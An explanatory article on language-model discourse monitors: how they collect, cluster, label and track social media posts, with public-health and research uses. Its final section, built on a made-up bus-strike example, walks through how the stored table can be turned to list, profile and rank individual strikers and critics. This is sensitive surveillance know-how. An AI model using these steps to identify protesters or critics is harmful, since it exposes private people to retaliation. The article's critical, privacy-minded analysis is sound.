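# Social media topic-tracking tools built on language models: surveillance, profiling and the limits of safeguards

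## What a discourse monitor is, who uses one, and why it is a dual-use tool

A discourse monitor is a system that collects public posts from social media, groups them by topic with a language model, and tracks the topics over time. It usually produces a chart or dashboard showing what people are posting about and which subjects are growing or fading. Researchers, health agencies, companies and governments use these systems to learn what large numbers of people are thinking or experiencing without asking them. Because the posts normally come with account names attached, the same system can, with little or no change, list the people behind a topic, profile them, or help someone identify them. This makes it a dual-use tool, meaning one that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes.

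The monitor reads posts with a language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. This training also enables the model to answer questions about new posts, such as whether a post is about immigration, how hostile it is, or what title would suit a batch of thirty. ChatGPT runs on models of this kind. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as a position in space, with posts about the same thing near each other. A cluster is a group of posts whose embeddings are close together, and the monitor treats it as one topic.

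The operator partly chooses what counts as "similar". Joh, Li and Hemsley (2025), in *How Growing Toxicity Manifests*, a study of posts about US immigration on X (formerly Twitter), tested an embedding model that accepts instructions. They gave it two sentences, one claiming that illegal immigration helps the US economy and the other that it hurts. The pair scored about 96 out of 100 for similarity when they asked for the topic, but about 72 when they asked for the writer's view of illegal immigration. For the study itself they asked for both topic and stance, and their 157 clusters include "Support for Migrant Communities" and "Anti-Immigration White Nationalism". A "topic" in a monitor can therefore be a political position, and a list of the people posting in it can identify those who hold that position.

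### Keyword search and manual reading

Before language models, one of the two main ways to follow a subject online was a keyword search, which returns every post containing a word on a list. Many words are ambiguous, so the results can include irrelevant posts. "Fenty" can mean the drug fentanyl or a make-up brand, and "smack" can mean heroin or a blow. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) found that in a sample of tweets from September 2022, 33 of the 492 containing "fenty" and 28 of the 5,895 containing "smack" concerned opioids.

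They then had four commercial language models judge each tweet, and scored the results with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines precision (the share of a system's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of all true cases that it finds). Keeping every "smack" tweet scores 0.009, while the models scored between 0.540 and 0.862. On a second set of tweets, not filtered by keyword, six published lists of drug words found between 5% and 39% of the opioid tweets, and the models found between 69% and 97%. Four of the six lists were more precise than any of the models, so the models are mainly useful for finding posts that a list misses. The models' recall figures are probably somewhat too high, especially GPT-4's, because the team hand-checked every tweet that GPT-4 had flagged but only a sample of those it had not.

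Carpenter and colleagues also replaced the slang in a set of tweets with the names of Pokémon characters, to imitate code words that no model could have learned. The models still found 59% of the opioid tweets on average, and 98% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids. Drug users often choose ambiguous slang to avoid surveillance and censorship. A monitor that uses context to recognize a new street name gives health agencies earlier notice of it, but also makes the name less effective at helping drug users avoid detection.

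The other option was to have people read the posts. Human readers understand context, but they are slow and not very consistent. The two annotators in the opioid study reached only moderate agreement (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and in one case all four models contradicted the main annotator and were right. Monash Business School's *Could AI help safeguard democracy?* describes how the economist Simon Angus and his team used software to measure whether more than 4,000 speeches by Australian political leaders sided with climate science or with denial of it. Angus estimated that the job would take human readers hundreds of hours and the software a few minutes.

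The cost has fallen just as far. Joh and colleagues collected almost nine million posts. They used a small, freely available model to discard the irrelevant ones for $14.66, and another to rate the hostility of the remaining 4.65 million for $20.52. Computing the embeddings took four and a half days on a single graphics card. A graduate student can afford this, and so can a local police department, a private investigator or an employer in a labour dispute.

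### What monitors can do for the public

The best case for these tools probably comes from public health. Carpenter and colleagues put opioid overdose deaths in the United States at over 55,000 in 2024, and *TikTok is a valuable data source for tracking the opioid crisis* reports that the official count runs at least six months behind. A health department that learns in July what was killing people in January has lost half a year in which it could have moved staff and supplies of naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses.

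Smith, Lavertu and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the opioid epidemic via social media discussions*, tested whether Reddit, a site of topic-based forums where most people write under pseudonyms, could help to close that gap. They forecast monthly death rates from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl, first from official data six months old and then from the same data plus the previous month's Reddit comments. Adding the Reddit data cut the average error by about 14%, from 0.0287 to 0.0246 deaths per 10,000 people. Both forecasts did badly during the pandemic, but even a modest gain like this is useful in a forecast of this kind.

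To compare Reddit with regional statistics, Smith and colleagues assigned 1,689,039 users to US states based on the local forums they had posted in (someone who writes in the Philadelphia forum probably lives in Pennsylvania) and followed their comments for more than ten years. Of these users, 258,591 had mentioned an opioid. Mentioning a drug doesn't mean using it, and the published results are curves for the country and its regions. But to produce those curves, the researchers needed a table that paired pseudonymous accounts with probable home states and a history of drug-related comments.

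Monitors can also catch things that nobody thought to ask about. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of a Reddit forum about the chatbot and built PuLSE, a monitor that raises an alert when a topic grows by more than chance would explain. They ran it over the archive as if the posts were arriving day by day. It raised an alert about people using ChatGPT for therapy on October 29, 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged that users were becoming emotionally reliant on its product. Some of this is hindsight, since the researchers picked out the therapy topic by hand, and the topic descriptions that PuLSE had learned from the forum's first 16 weeks never produced an alert. But the posts were public, and a company or regulator with a working monitor could have seen the trend. A live version of the analysis now updates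 every day.

Policy researchers have a different problem, because consultations and surveys tend to miss people without the time to answer them. *PolicyPulse* (Colby, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that sorts Reddit discussions into themes with supporting quotations. It recovered 11 of the 15 themes in an authoritative report on climate change and 16 of 19 in one on children and social media. Eleven policy researchers who tried it found about two more themes in a short session than they did with their usual methods, but they complained that they could not tell who was speaking. This matters because Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, so a careful analyst has good reason to want the age, sex and location of the people discussing each theme. The obvious way to get this information is to profile the users by inferring it from their posts.

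The last research use is the study of public argument. Joh and colleagues found that users whose posts grew more toxic over six months drifted towards alarmist topics such as secret flights of migrants, while those whose posts grew milder moved towards law and procedure. The differences were statistically significant but very small, accounting for around 0.2% of the total variation. Angus has proposed a permanent "Observatory of Democratic Narratives" that would analyse divisive political language moments after a politician uses it, for the benefit of the public as well as the government. He added that governments "should never be tempted to use AI tools for mass surveillance".

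### The security case and where the practice came from

Security agencies and the firms that sell to them make a broader case. Dekens (2026), in *Social media monitoring for government*, a guide from the vendor ShadowDragon, argues that an agency that ignores social media has a dangerous blind spot. According to Dekens, eyewitness posts with locations attached help emergency services reach a disaster sooner, and changes in tone or coded language can reveal an attack in preparation. The guide's examples include rescue teams using posts to set priorities during Hurricane Sandy, Los Angeles officials following complaints about road closures, and French authorities tracking the planned routes of the Yellow Vest protests. These are a vendor's claims, and Dekens gives no figures on how often such monitoring worked or what it missed. The emergency case is still plausible, because a person trapped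 by a flood who posts a location wants someone to find it. But the guide presents the same tool as a way to track protest routes, and it closes by advertising "digital identity resolution", which means working out who is behind an account.

Marketing firms practised "social listening", tracking what customers write about a brand, well before intelligence agencies had a name for similar work, and the techniques carried over to intelligence. The term "social media intelligence", or SOCMINT, comes from *#Intelligence*, an April 2012 paper by David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, with Jamie Bartlett and Carl Miller. In a press release from their publisher, the London think tank Demos (2012), Bartlett presented the paper as a blueprint for balancing privacy and security.

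Miller's *surveillance needs a status update* (Prospect, 2012) draws the central distinction between open and intrusive collection. Open material is what people have willingly made public, and Miller argued that governments should be able to read it just as companies and universities can. Collection becomes intrusive when the state uses its special powers to break through someone's privacy settings. For intrusive collection, Miller listed six principles, including proportionality, proper authority with outside oversight, and a reasonable prospect of success. A discourse monitor reads only public posts, so its collection is entirely open and the six principles were never meant to apply to it.

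In a later interview, AFCEA's *A New -INT Looms for Social Media*, Omand drew a distinction that fits the monitor much better. He said that sending a tweet is like shouting out of a window, and nobody can object if people in the street listen. But he distinguished reading public posts, which he compared to standing in a street and looking at passers-by, from following one person and noting all their movements. The latter is directed surveillance, which in most democracies would require a senior police officer's approval. He also conceded that people who tweet do not necessarily expect the government to store everything they write and analyse it over time, and he warned of "mission creep", the gradual spread of a power beyond its original purpose. Privacy International's *Social Media Intelligence*, an explainer from a campaign group, goes further and classes the whole practice as "a form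 of overt and covert surveillance". Even without going that far, Omand's distinction is hard to maintain for a monitor, because everyone's posts are already stored and a user can follow one person by sorting the table by a different column, whereas a police officer has to walk after them.

### Four parties and a bus strike

A discourse monitor can involve four parties. The author writes posts that the monitor collects, usually without knowing it. The operator runs the monitor and holds the raw posts. The reader sees only what the operator publishes. The re-user applies the released code, method or data to another purpose, perhaps years later and without contacting the people who built the monitor. A safeguard may restrict one of these parties but not the others, and much of the disagreement over whether a monitor is "safe" comes from people having different parties in mind.

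The research already described shows how this happens. Joh and colleagues disclosed no user names, which protects the people who posted from the paper's readers. But the researchers themselves had singled out 8,180 accounts with at least 50 posts each, fitted a trend line to each account's hostility, and sorted 718 into a group that was becoming more hostile and 406 into a group that was becoming less hostile. They acknowledge that others could misuse such work to justify censorship or punishment of particular groups. Carpenter and colleagues condone monitoring only "at the population level" and strongly oppose its use to profile or criminalise individuals. They share their tweets only on reasonable request, but their code is public, and someone with a different set of tweets can use it without theirs.

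Other researchers give the same warning about their own tools. *Perceive, Refine, Reason* (2026) presents a system for analysing the images that elected US officials post on Facebook. Officials have a weak claim to privacy in that role, but the paper cautions that others could use the system's components to analyse private individuals. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026) notes that methods for organising hostile rhetoric could be used for surveillance.

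The later arguments use a made-up example in which bus drivers in a city go on strike and a university team sets up a monitor to study how public opinion develops. Over 12 weeks, the monitor collects 60,000 posts by 9,000 authors. Most of the clusters are large and cover routine topics such as delays, fares and whether the drivers deserve a pay rise. One small cluster, about the picketing of a particular depot, has 140 posts by 22 authors, one of whom wrote 40 of them.

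On the published chart, that cluster is a thin line representing less than a quarter of one percent of the posts. A reader learns that some people discussed a picket and that the discussion peaked in, say, the seventh week. The operator can see much more, and could read the posts of all 22 people in an afternoon. An author who wrote 40 of the 140 posts looks like an organiser, but could also be a bored neighbour, a local reporter or an angry passenger.

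If the team adopts a rule against publishing any cluster with fewer than 25 authors, the picket disappears from the reader's chart. The operator still has the 140 posts, the 22 account names and the tally that ranks one of them first. A security contractor for the bus company could also download the team's code, collect the same public posts and run it without the rule.

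## How posts become topics that are tracked over time

A discourse monitor is a chain of fairly simple programs, each of which works on the output of the one before. It takes in raw posts and produces a list of topics, each with a size, a name and a tone that the operator can follow from week to week. If the monitor misses a post at collection or puts it in the wrong cluster, the error carries into every later chart.

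### Collecting the posts

Some platforms offer an API, an interface through which outside programs can request data. Bluesky, a public network similar to X, has an unusually open one. For *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), Chou, Zhou and colleagues used it in August 2025 to list about 25 million accounts and request all their posts, and found some 1.6 billion in under two weeks. To get new posts as they appear, an operator can instead connect to Bluesky's "firehose", an open stream of all public activity on the network.

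X is harder to collect from, so Joh and colleagues used scraping, in which software copies what a website shows to visitors. They hired a commercial service to run searches on X's search page. The page stopped working properly when it received too many keywords, so they searched for broad words like "migrant" and "refugee" together with words for the United States. The service could not collect reposts, and X does not clearly document how its "latest" results differ from its "top" ones. The searches returned nearly nine million results, but nobody outside the company can say what share of the relevant posts that is.

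The operator's choices also shape the sample. *Temporal Narrative Monitoring in Dynamic Information Environments* (Farr, Prochaska and colleagues, 2026) followed reactions to the US capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 through 9,914 posts on X, all with at least 50 reposts. This threshold keeps the data small and relevant, but it leaves out nearly everyone who is not widely read, and the monitor can't pick up a new story until it has spread.

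Repetition is a serious problem for topic tracking. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) examines accounts that post mostly in Chinese but appear among the posts X classifies as Japanese. The accounts' 516 million posts contained only about 14.5 million distinct texts. One message accounted for more than 65 million posts, but only 2,327 of them matched exactly before the researchers removed emoji, links, spaces and other small variations. A topic tracker that skips this cleaning will show a spam campaign as the public's main concern.

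### Filtering for relevance

The next step filters the collected posts for relevance. Joh and colleagues asked a small language model whether each post was about immigration and whether it was about the United States. Against 300 posts that two people had labelled, the model scored an F1 of 0.92 on the first question and 0.81 on the second. Most of its mistakes were false positives, including a post about photographing the annual bird migration. The filter kept a little over half of the posts. The team expected the clustering step to set most of the irrelevant ones aside. That is reasonable for posts about birds, but less so for British posts about migrants in hotels, which read much like American posts about immigration.

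False negatives are worse than false positives because no later step can recover a discarded post. That makes the gain in recall that Carpenter and colleagues measured on opioid slang especially important for monitoring. They had each model reason about a tweet in free text before answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". On the 100 example tweets used to design the prompt, this reasoning step raised GPT-4's accuracy from 95% to 100%, while asking it to reconsider its answers made it less accurate. They drew their main test from about 3 million tweets by 1,628 users in New York and California, and hand-labelled 4,062 of them, of which 114 concerned opioids.

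GPT-5 flagged 107 tweets as opioid-related, 85 of them correctly. The word lists found far fewer relevant tweets, partly because two of the six lists, including the US Drug Enforcement Administration's, did not contain the words "fentanyl" or "opioid". However, commercial model providers block some material. GPT-4 returned a content-restriction error for 987 tweets containing the word "lean" (also a name for a codeine drink), only three of which were about opioids. The blocking therefore lost few relevant tweets here, but a team studying violent threats could lose many of the posts it needs.

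An operator who knows the filter's error rates can correct its total. *Perceive, Refine, Reason* gives a formula for counting objects in images that works equally well for posts: the raw count times precision, divided by recall. For GPT-5, 107 × 0.794 ÷ 0.746 gives 114, the true number. The match is exact because the error rates were measured on the same tweets. On later posts, the correction holds only while the error rates stay the same. But slang changes, and the test with Pokémon names showed that the models miss many more posts when the code words are new. The count of opioid posts can therefore fall because users have changed their vocabulary, even if drug use hasn't changed.

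### Summaries and embeddings

Some monitoring tools have a language model summarize each item before embedding it, as Anthropic's Clio does with chatbot conversations. The summary leaves out greetings and digressions so that the embedding reflects the subject. It can also omit an important detail or add a false one, and the later steps work from the summary. Most posts are short enough to embed as they are, and the systems described here summarize only whole clusters.

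The embedding step turns a text into a list of numbers. The list had 384 numbers in Morse, Runfola and Ford's *Comment-level Topic Drift Analysis in the Reddit Corpus* (2026), 768 in the study by Ichikawa and colleagues, and 4,096 in the immigration study. Closeness between two lists is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The main failure at this step is that texts expressing opposite opinions can get similar lists. A general-purpose embedding model gave a similarity of 0.864 to two sentences, one saying that illegal immigration helps the economy and the other saying that it hurts the economy. Joh and colleagues therefore chose a model that accepts instructions.

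Long lists also make groups of posts hard to tell apart, because with hundreds of dimensions the distance from a post to its nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest one. Many monitors therefore compress the lists with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbours together. Joh and colleagues reduced each list from 4,096 numbers to five. They could not run UMAP on all 4.65 million posts, so they fitted it to a random tenth and used the result to place the rest.

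### Clustering

The clustering step takes the embeddings and returns a cluster number for each post. The classic method is k-means, which looks for the division of the posts that minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \boldsymbol{\mu}_j \rVert^2$$

The operator picks the number of clusters, $k$, in advance. $C_j$ is the set of posts in cluster $j$, $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the embedding of post $i$, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$, which is the average of its embeddings. The double bars stand for straight-line distance. The method tries to minimise the sum of the squared distances from every post to the centre of its own cluster.

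The usual procedure starts with rough guesses at the cluster centres, assigns each post to the nearest one, recomputes each centre as the average of its posts, and repeats. The total squared distance between posts and their centres never rises between rounds, but the procedure can settle on a division that is better than similar ones without being the best overall, so the result depends on the starting guesses. The method also puts every post in a cluster, however poorly it fits. Its main advantage is speed. Morse and colleagues applied it to 12.7 billion Reddit comments from 2006 to 2022, with 50 clusters in each of 204 months. Most clusters were recognisable subjects such as film or dating, but some consisted of replies like "ha" and "link".

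HDBSCAN, the main alternative, groups densely packed posts into clusters and marks everything else as noise. The operator sets a minimum cluster size instead of a number of clusters. The noise is often about half of the data or more: about half of the posts in the Venezuela study, and 57.7% of the 1.2 million texts on which Ichikawa and colleagues ran the method. They then assigned every leftover text to its nearest cluster, and they warn that a cluster's label describes only its core, so they used the clusters to survey what kinds of text existed and took no percentages from them.

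The number of topics found depends heavily on the settings researchers choose, as well as on the debate itself. In the immigration study, a first pass put about 90% of the posts into one cluster, so the team ran HDBSCAN again inside each large cluster, and then again inside the results. They got 157 second-level topics with a minimum cluster size of 1,000 posts, but only four with a minimum of 2,000.

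In the bus-strike example, this setting determines whether the picket appears as a topic. With a minimum of 100 posts, the 140 posts about the depot could form their own cluster. With a minimum of 200, the tool would treat them as noise or include them in a larger cluster about the strike. Someone reading the chart can't tell whether nobody discussed a topic or it fell below the minimum.

### Naming the clusters

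At this point a cluster is only a number, and someone has to say what it is about. For several years the standard answer was BERTopic, which Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, built from embeddings, UMAP, HDBSCAN and a formula for finding a cluster's most characteristic words. The formula is called class-based TF-IDF:

$$W_{t,c} = \mathrm{tf}_{t,c} \cdot \log\left(1 + \frac{A}{\mathrm{tf}_t}\right)$$

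$W_{t,c}$ is the weight of word $t$ in cluster $c$. It is calculated by multiplying $\mathrm{tf}_{t,c}$, the number of times the word occurs in that cluster, by a logarithm that shrinks as the word becomes more common overall. Inside the logarithm, $A$ is the average number of words per cluster and $\mathrm{tf}_t$ is the number of times the word occurs in all clusters. The added 1 keeps the weight positive.

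Suppose the strike clusters average 30,000 words, and "depot" and "bus" each occur 90 times in the picket cluster. "Depot" occurs 100 times in all the posts, so its weight is 90 × log(301), or about 514. "Bus" occurs 40,000 times, so its weight is 90 × log(1.75), or about 50. The cluster's label will start with "depot".

Grootendorst's method for following topics over time keeps the same clusters and recounts the words separately for each period, so the words for a topic about cars can shift from "vehicle" to "Tesla". He says the same recount works for other information attached to a text, "such as author or journal". Recounting by author can list the words a given person uses on a given topic, without new embedding or clustering.

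Language models are now used to interpret the lists of keywords. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026), a study of conservative discussion on Truth Social and Reddit, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 ten keywords and the twenty most representative posts for each of 60 topics. For each topic, the model returned a label of two to five words, up to three alternatives, a confidence score and a short rationale citing supporting posts. The researchers also used the model to help decide which topics overlapped, and reduced the 60 to 37.

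Labels of this kind read well, so their faults are easy to miss. In the immigration study, three clusters had the same label, "Illegal Immigration Debate". Close reading showed that one was about the difference between asylum seekers and illegal immigrants, another was about the term "illegal immigrants" itself, and the third was mostly angry condemnation. Ichikawa and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to back each label with a verbatim quotation, and then had it merge 750 labels into nine categories. When they repeated the categorisation of topics, agreement between runs was only 0.53, about as low as between the two human annotators in the opioid study. It rose to 0.66 after they rewrote the category definitions. They also point out that the same model invented the categories and applied them, so applying them cannot reveal errors in the categories, which only people reading the posts can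 find.

### Letting a model correct the clusters

Since about 2025, researchers have also used language models to check and repair clusters. Islam (2026), in *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs*, treats each cluster as provisional. A model, GPT-4o in the main tests, summarises the five posts nearest the cluster's centre and then decides whether they support the summary. If they don't, the system discards the cluster. It then merges clusters with nearly identical summaries, writes labels, merges similar labels, and has the model assign a label to every post.

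Islam tested this on 20,000 tweets about veganism from 2019 and 2020 and on 13,032 Bluesky posts from June 2025, only 1,752 of which were unique. Two experts judged whether the assigned theme fitted the text in 500 posts from each platform:

| Method | Fitting theme, X | Fitting theme, Bluesky |
|---|---|---|
| BERTopic | 38.7% | 42.4% |
| Matching by embeddings alone | 56.2% | 53.6% |
| TopicGPT (a model proposes the topics) | 72.8% | 68.4% |
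| Model-refined clusters, GPT-4o | 78.4% | 89.8% |

This is a large improvement, though it probably came more from the last stage than from the repairs. When Islam compared how similar the posts within each cluster were, the refined clusters did not differ significantly from the original ones on either platform. The biggest change was that a model read each post and picked a label for it, whereas the older methods relied on word counts or distances. The coherence check also covers only the five most central posts, which are the most likely to fit. The remaining errors came from sarcasm, overlapping themes and single words. For example, a mention of skincare could be enough to put a post under ethical consumption.

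*Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2025) modifies k-means by periodically replacing each cluster's average with the embedding of a written summary of its posts, then continuing as usual. The operator gets a readable description of every cluster, and the number of model calls depends on the number of clusters, not posts, which suits a live stream. On a set of banking questions with 77 known categories, accuracy rose from 66.2% for plain k-means to 67.9%, but a version that picked out existing sentences, with no language model, reached 67.5%. Clustering was much less accurate on texts labelled by emotion, where k-means scored 20.7% and the best new version 24.2%.

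### Matching clusters from one week to the next

Clustering each week's posts separately gives a fresh set of clusters every week, with no indication of which ones continue an old topic. The usual solution is to compare the centres. For two centres $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, cosine similarity is

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

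The top is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two lengths.

Imagine embeddings of only three numbers. In week 6 of the strike, the picket cluster has its centre at (0.8, 0.6, 0). Week 7 produces one cluster with its centre at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and another at (0.8, 0, 0.6). All three have length 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1 and only the top matters:

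- Picket and first cluster: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96
- Picket and second cluster: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.64

The monitor links the picket to the cluster that scored 0.96 and draws one continuous line through both weeks. Farr and colleagues set the threshold for a match above 0.85, so the other cluster, at 0.64, would count as a new topic. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (Grofsky, 2025), which deals with security logs, requires only 0.5. Under that rule, if the picket topic had disappeared in week 7, the monitor would have connected its line to the second cluster and reported that the topic had continued. Some embedding models produce higher similarity scores than others, so a threshold from one system can't safely be copied into another.

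*Modeling Political Discourse with Sentence-BERT and BERTopic* (2025) also uses a threshold of 0.5, but compares the characteristic words of each month's topics instead of their centres. It lets topics split and merge, as real discussions do. Grofsky's matching is one to one, so if the picket discussion split in two, one half would continue the existing line and the other would appear as a new topic.

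In the Venezuela study, the monitor analysed posts in twelve-hour windows, starting a new window every four hours. It found 37 storylines. Half lasted eight hours or less, and the longest, which followed mainstream news coverage, lasted 88 hours. When people checked 1,033 posts, 91% were in a suitable cluster, and posts near the centre fitted better than those at the edge. Farr and colleagues also report a median drift of 0.32 for how far storylines moved, but the method they describe cannot produce that figure. They define drift as 1 minus the similarity of linked cluster centres, and they link centres only when the similarity is above 0.85, so drift should always be below 0.15. Either the rule or the measurement was different from the description, so the drift results are best disregarded.

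Morse and colleagues had too many months of data for pairwise matching to be convenient, so they clustered the cluster centres. The 204 months with 50 centres each gave 10,200 points, which they sorted into 1,005 lasting topic groups. They then tested whether each group had moved in a consistent direction. A topic's centre shifts a little every month because different people are posting, and these random steps can add up to a long distance. The test compares the actual path with such a random walk to check whether the steps tend in one direction. A group about religion passed (p = 0.001), but a group about laughing did not (p = 0.15). Any monitor that reports a "shift in the debate" without a test of this kind may be reporting random variation.

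### Alerts on growth and tone

Once clusters have a history, the monitor can raise an alert when something changes. Under Grofsky's rules, which are typical, a cluster is new if it has no match in the previous week. A matched cluster is growing if it has at least 30 items and more than 1.5 times as many as the week before, decaying if it has fewer than half as many, and drifting if its centre has moved by 0.2 or more.

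These rules did very badly when Grofsky tested them on twelve weeks of artificial security logs written with known trends. The alerts' F1 score, averaged over growth, drift and decay, was 0.08, and replacing k-means with HDBSCAN raised it only to 0.10. The rules failed because they compared each week with the week before, which can detect only sudden jumps. Comparing each week with the topic's recent average level instead raised the score to 0.49, and to 0.96 when the rule received the true topic sizes without any clustering errors. The test had only 16 labelled cases and no social media posts, so the exact scores mean little, but the reason for the failure applies to any monitor.

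For example, suppose the picket draws 5, 7, 10, 14, 20 and 28 posts in weeks 2 to 7. Posts have grown more than fivefold, but no week has more than 1.5 times as many as the one before, so the growth alert never triggers. Week 7 does stand out against the average of the previous five weeks, at 2.5 times that average of 11.2. But 28 posts is still below the minimum of 30, so an operator who wants to catch this growth must also lower the minimum, which brings more false alarms from other small clusters.

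For alerts on tone, a language model scores each post and the monitor averages the scores by cluster. Joh and colleagues used a small open model to rate hostility from 1 to 5. Its scores correlated at 0.72 with human ratings on a public set of texts, compared with 0.77 for a model that cost nearly ten times as much. Chou and colleagues tested three open models that each run on a single consumer graphics card, using only Bluesky posts on which the platform's moderators and two researchers all agreed. The models caught 81% to 97% of the rude, intolerant or threatening posts and correctly passed 91% to 100% of the others, about as well as commercial models. Unfiltered posts are harder to classify because people disagree about some of them. In the rudeness test, the human raters agreed on only 83% to 92% of the posts.

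When threats are rare, a model can score well and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. A model that correctly passes 99% of harmless posts will still wrongly flag about 600 of the 60,000 strike posts as threats. Chou and colleagues found that Bluesky had labelled 33 posts as threats in a sample of 4.3 million. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the platform's moderation catches only 22% of harmful posts, so the true number of threats is probably higher. It would have to be far higher for most of the model's flags to be correct.

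### Following authors through the topics

An average can also rise without anyone becoming angrier, if calm people leave a discussion and hostile people join it. To distinguish this from people becoming angrier, a researcher has to follow the same people over time, as Joh and colleagues did in their trajectory analysis. They followed 8,180 active accounts, which made up 0.68% of the authors but wrote nearly 18% of the posts. Each post already had a position in the five-dimensional space, so each account's posts, in chronological order, formed a path through it.

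The team estimated a position for each of 194 days by drawing straight lines between posts. They averaged the paths of the accounts whose hostility was rising and compared them with the paths of equally hostile accounts that showed no trend. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, they shuffled the group labels 4,999 times and counted how often a random split gave a difference as large. They did the same for accounts whose hostility was falling. They then labeled each point on the average path with the topic of the nearest posts.

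The method is clever, but its results are weak evidence about any single person. The straight lines place authors on days when they wrote nothing, possibly in the middle of a topic they never mentioned. The four p-values lie between 0.023 and 0.045, which meets the usual standard of 0.05 but not the 0.01 given in the paper's own description of the test. The sorting of accounts is even less reliable. The team fitted 8,180 trend lines and kept the 1,124 with p below 0.05, but about 409 would have passed by chance even if nobody's tone had changed. Perhaps a third of the accounts labelled as becoming more or less hostile were therefore doing neither. Such errors mostly blur a comparison of group averages, but anyone who used the labels to list individuals would be making a false claim about each mislabelled person.

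### What the monitor has to store

All of these steps depend on a table with one row per post. For the bus strike, a few of its 60,000 rows might look like this:

| Post text | Time | Author identifier | Cluster label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot gate again tomorrow, bring coffee | Week 7, Tuesday 21:14 | 0417 | Picket at the depot |
| 40 minutes waiting for the number 12 | Week 7, Wednesday 08:02 | 6233 | Delays |
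| My daughter's school is on the 12 route too | Week 7, Wednesday 08:10 | 0417 | Delays |

The monitor needs each post's text to compute embeddings and write labels, and again whenever the operator switches to a better model. It needs the timestamp for matching and alerts, and the cluster label for the chart. Most systems also keep the embedding, which takes little space. Grofsky stores each one in 768 bytes, and at that size the embeddings of all the strike posts would fit in 46 megabytes.

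The author identifier is the column an operator needs least, since posts per topic can be counted without it. But without it, the operator can't tell whether 140 posts came from 22 people or from one. Ichikawa and colleagues needed it to recognise coordinated accounts, Islam to limit how many posts each user contributed, and Morse and colleagues to remove comments from deleted accounts. A rule against publishing clusters with fewer than 25 authors protects the people in the table, but it also requires the identifier to count them.

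Deleting the author column afterwards may not help much either. Singh and colleagues describe how the address of every Bluesky post contains its author's permanent identifier, which a public directory links to the account's current name. An operator who drops the column but keeps the addresses, perhaps to check later whether a post still exists, can still identify the account behind each post.

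## How a topic monitor is turned on individuals and groups

A monitor built to count posts by topic already stores nearly everything an operator needs to study the people who wrote them. In the bus-strike example, four small changes would let an operator use the university team's stored table against the strikers and their supporters. Three of the changes work with the table as it is, and the other needs one extra column.

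### Four changes to the bus-strike monitor

The simplest change, which needs only a spreadsheet, is to sort the table by author instead of topic. The 140 posts about the depot picket, a thin line on the published chart, become a list of 22 accounts, headed by one that wrote 40 of the posts. The operator can then pull up everything else those 22 accounts posted during the 12 weeks, including posts the monitor had filed under delays or fares. Commercial products already offer both views. According to the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, software that vendors sell to police produces running reports on "topics, groups, and individuals of interest".

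Clustering errors would wrongly put some people on that list. If the strike monitor put 91% of posts in a suitable cluster, as Farr and colleagues' monitor did, about 13 of the 140 picket posts would belong elsewhere. The 21 less active authors wrote fewer than five picket posts each on average, so a single misfiled post may have put some of them on the list.

The operator can also choose a topic so narrow that belonging to it is sensitive. An author in a cluster about drivers planning to call in sick on strike days could lose a job, whereas being in the "delays" cluster reveals little more than an interest in buses. The operator can find such a narrow cluster by lowering the minimum cluster size or running the clustering again inside the picket cluster, and topic researchers routinely do both. Health topics are sensitive even without this narrowing. It would be alarming if an insurer had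 a list of the 258,591 Reddit accounts that Smith and colleagues found mentioning an opioid.

Stance labels can show whom people oppose, not just what they are discussing. Stance detection classifies a text as for or against a given target, and it used to depend mostly on models trained with labelled examples. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models with one reusable instruction that has blanks for the target and the text. The strike team could enter "the drivers' pay claim" as the target to get a rough opinion poll, while a contractor could enter the name of the bus company's chief executive to get a list of the executive's critics.

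The labels in that test were often wrong. The best model scored a weighted F1 of 0.80 on tweets about US politicians, and none reached 0.70 on the other two sets of posts. These were small or older models, and current ones are probably better. But the instruction also allowed only two answers, "for" or "against". A parent who writes that the strike has ruined the school run may have no opinion of the company, yet a model following an instruction like this one would still label the post as for or against it.

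An operator can look for the influential members of a group by tracking who replies to whom. The data must include a column showing which post each reply answers, which platforms usually supply. Protest researchers mapped influence among users long before language models could read posts. *Broadcasters and Hidden Influentials in Online Protest Diffusion* (2012) compared users' positions in the general network with the number of protest messages they received. It identified 8,472 "hidden influentials", who had unremarkable networks but attracted many protest messages, and included rankings of the top 20 users. *What can Social Media teach us about protests?* (2013) started from six leaders of Chile's student movement and looked for the people who influenced them.

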